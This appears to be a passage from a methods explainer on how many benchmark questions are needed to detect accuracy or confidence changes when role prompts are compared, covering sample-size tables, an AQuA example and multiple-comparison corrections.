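| Share of questions on which the result changes | Questions needed to detect a two-point difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 1,960 |
| 20% | about 3,920 |
| 30% | about 5,880 |

In one comparison by Kim, Yang and Jung on AQuA, the result changed on almost 30% of the questions. With only 254 questions, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9.5 points. It can still detect smaller differences but will miss them more often, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes.

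Large inflation takes far fewer questions to detect. Suppose again that the result changes on 10% of questions, and that the change in confidence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, independently of accuracy. About 100 questions would be enough to detect inflation of 10 points. But a test of that size could easily miss a change in accuracy of several points, so it couldn't show that the role had left accuracy unchanged.

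Testing many roles increases the chance of a false alarm. If six openings are each compared with using no role at the 5% level, at least one comparison would give a false alarm about a quarter of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent and none of the openings has any effect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by six, which raises the number of questions needed to detect a two-point difference from about 1,960 to about 3,000. An evaluator with a smaller budget can choose one main comparison before the test, such as the named expert against the invented name, and treat the others as exploratory.
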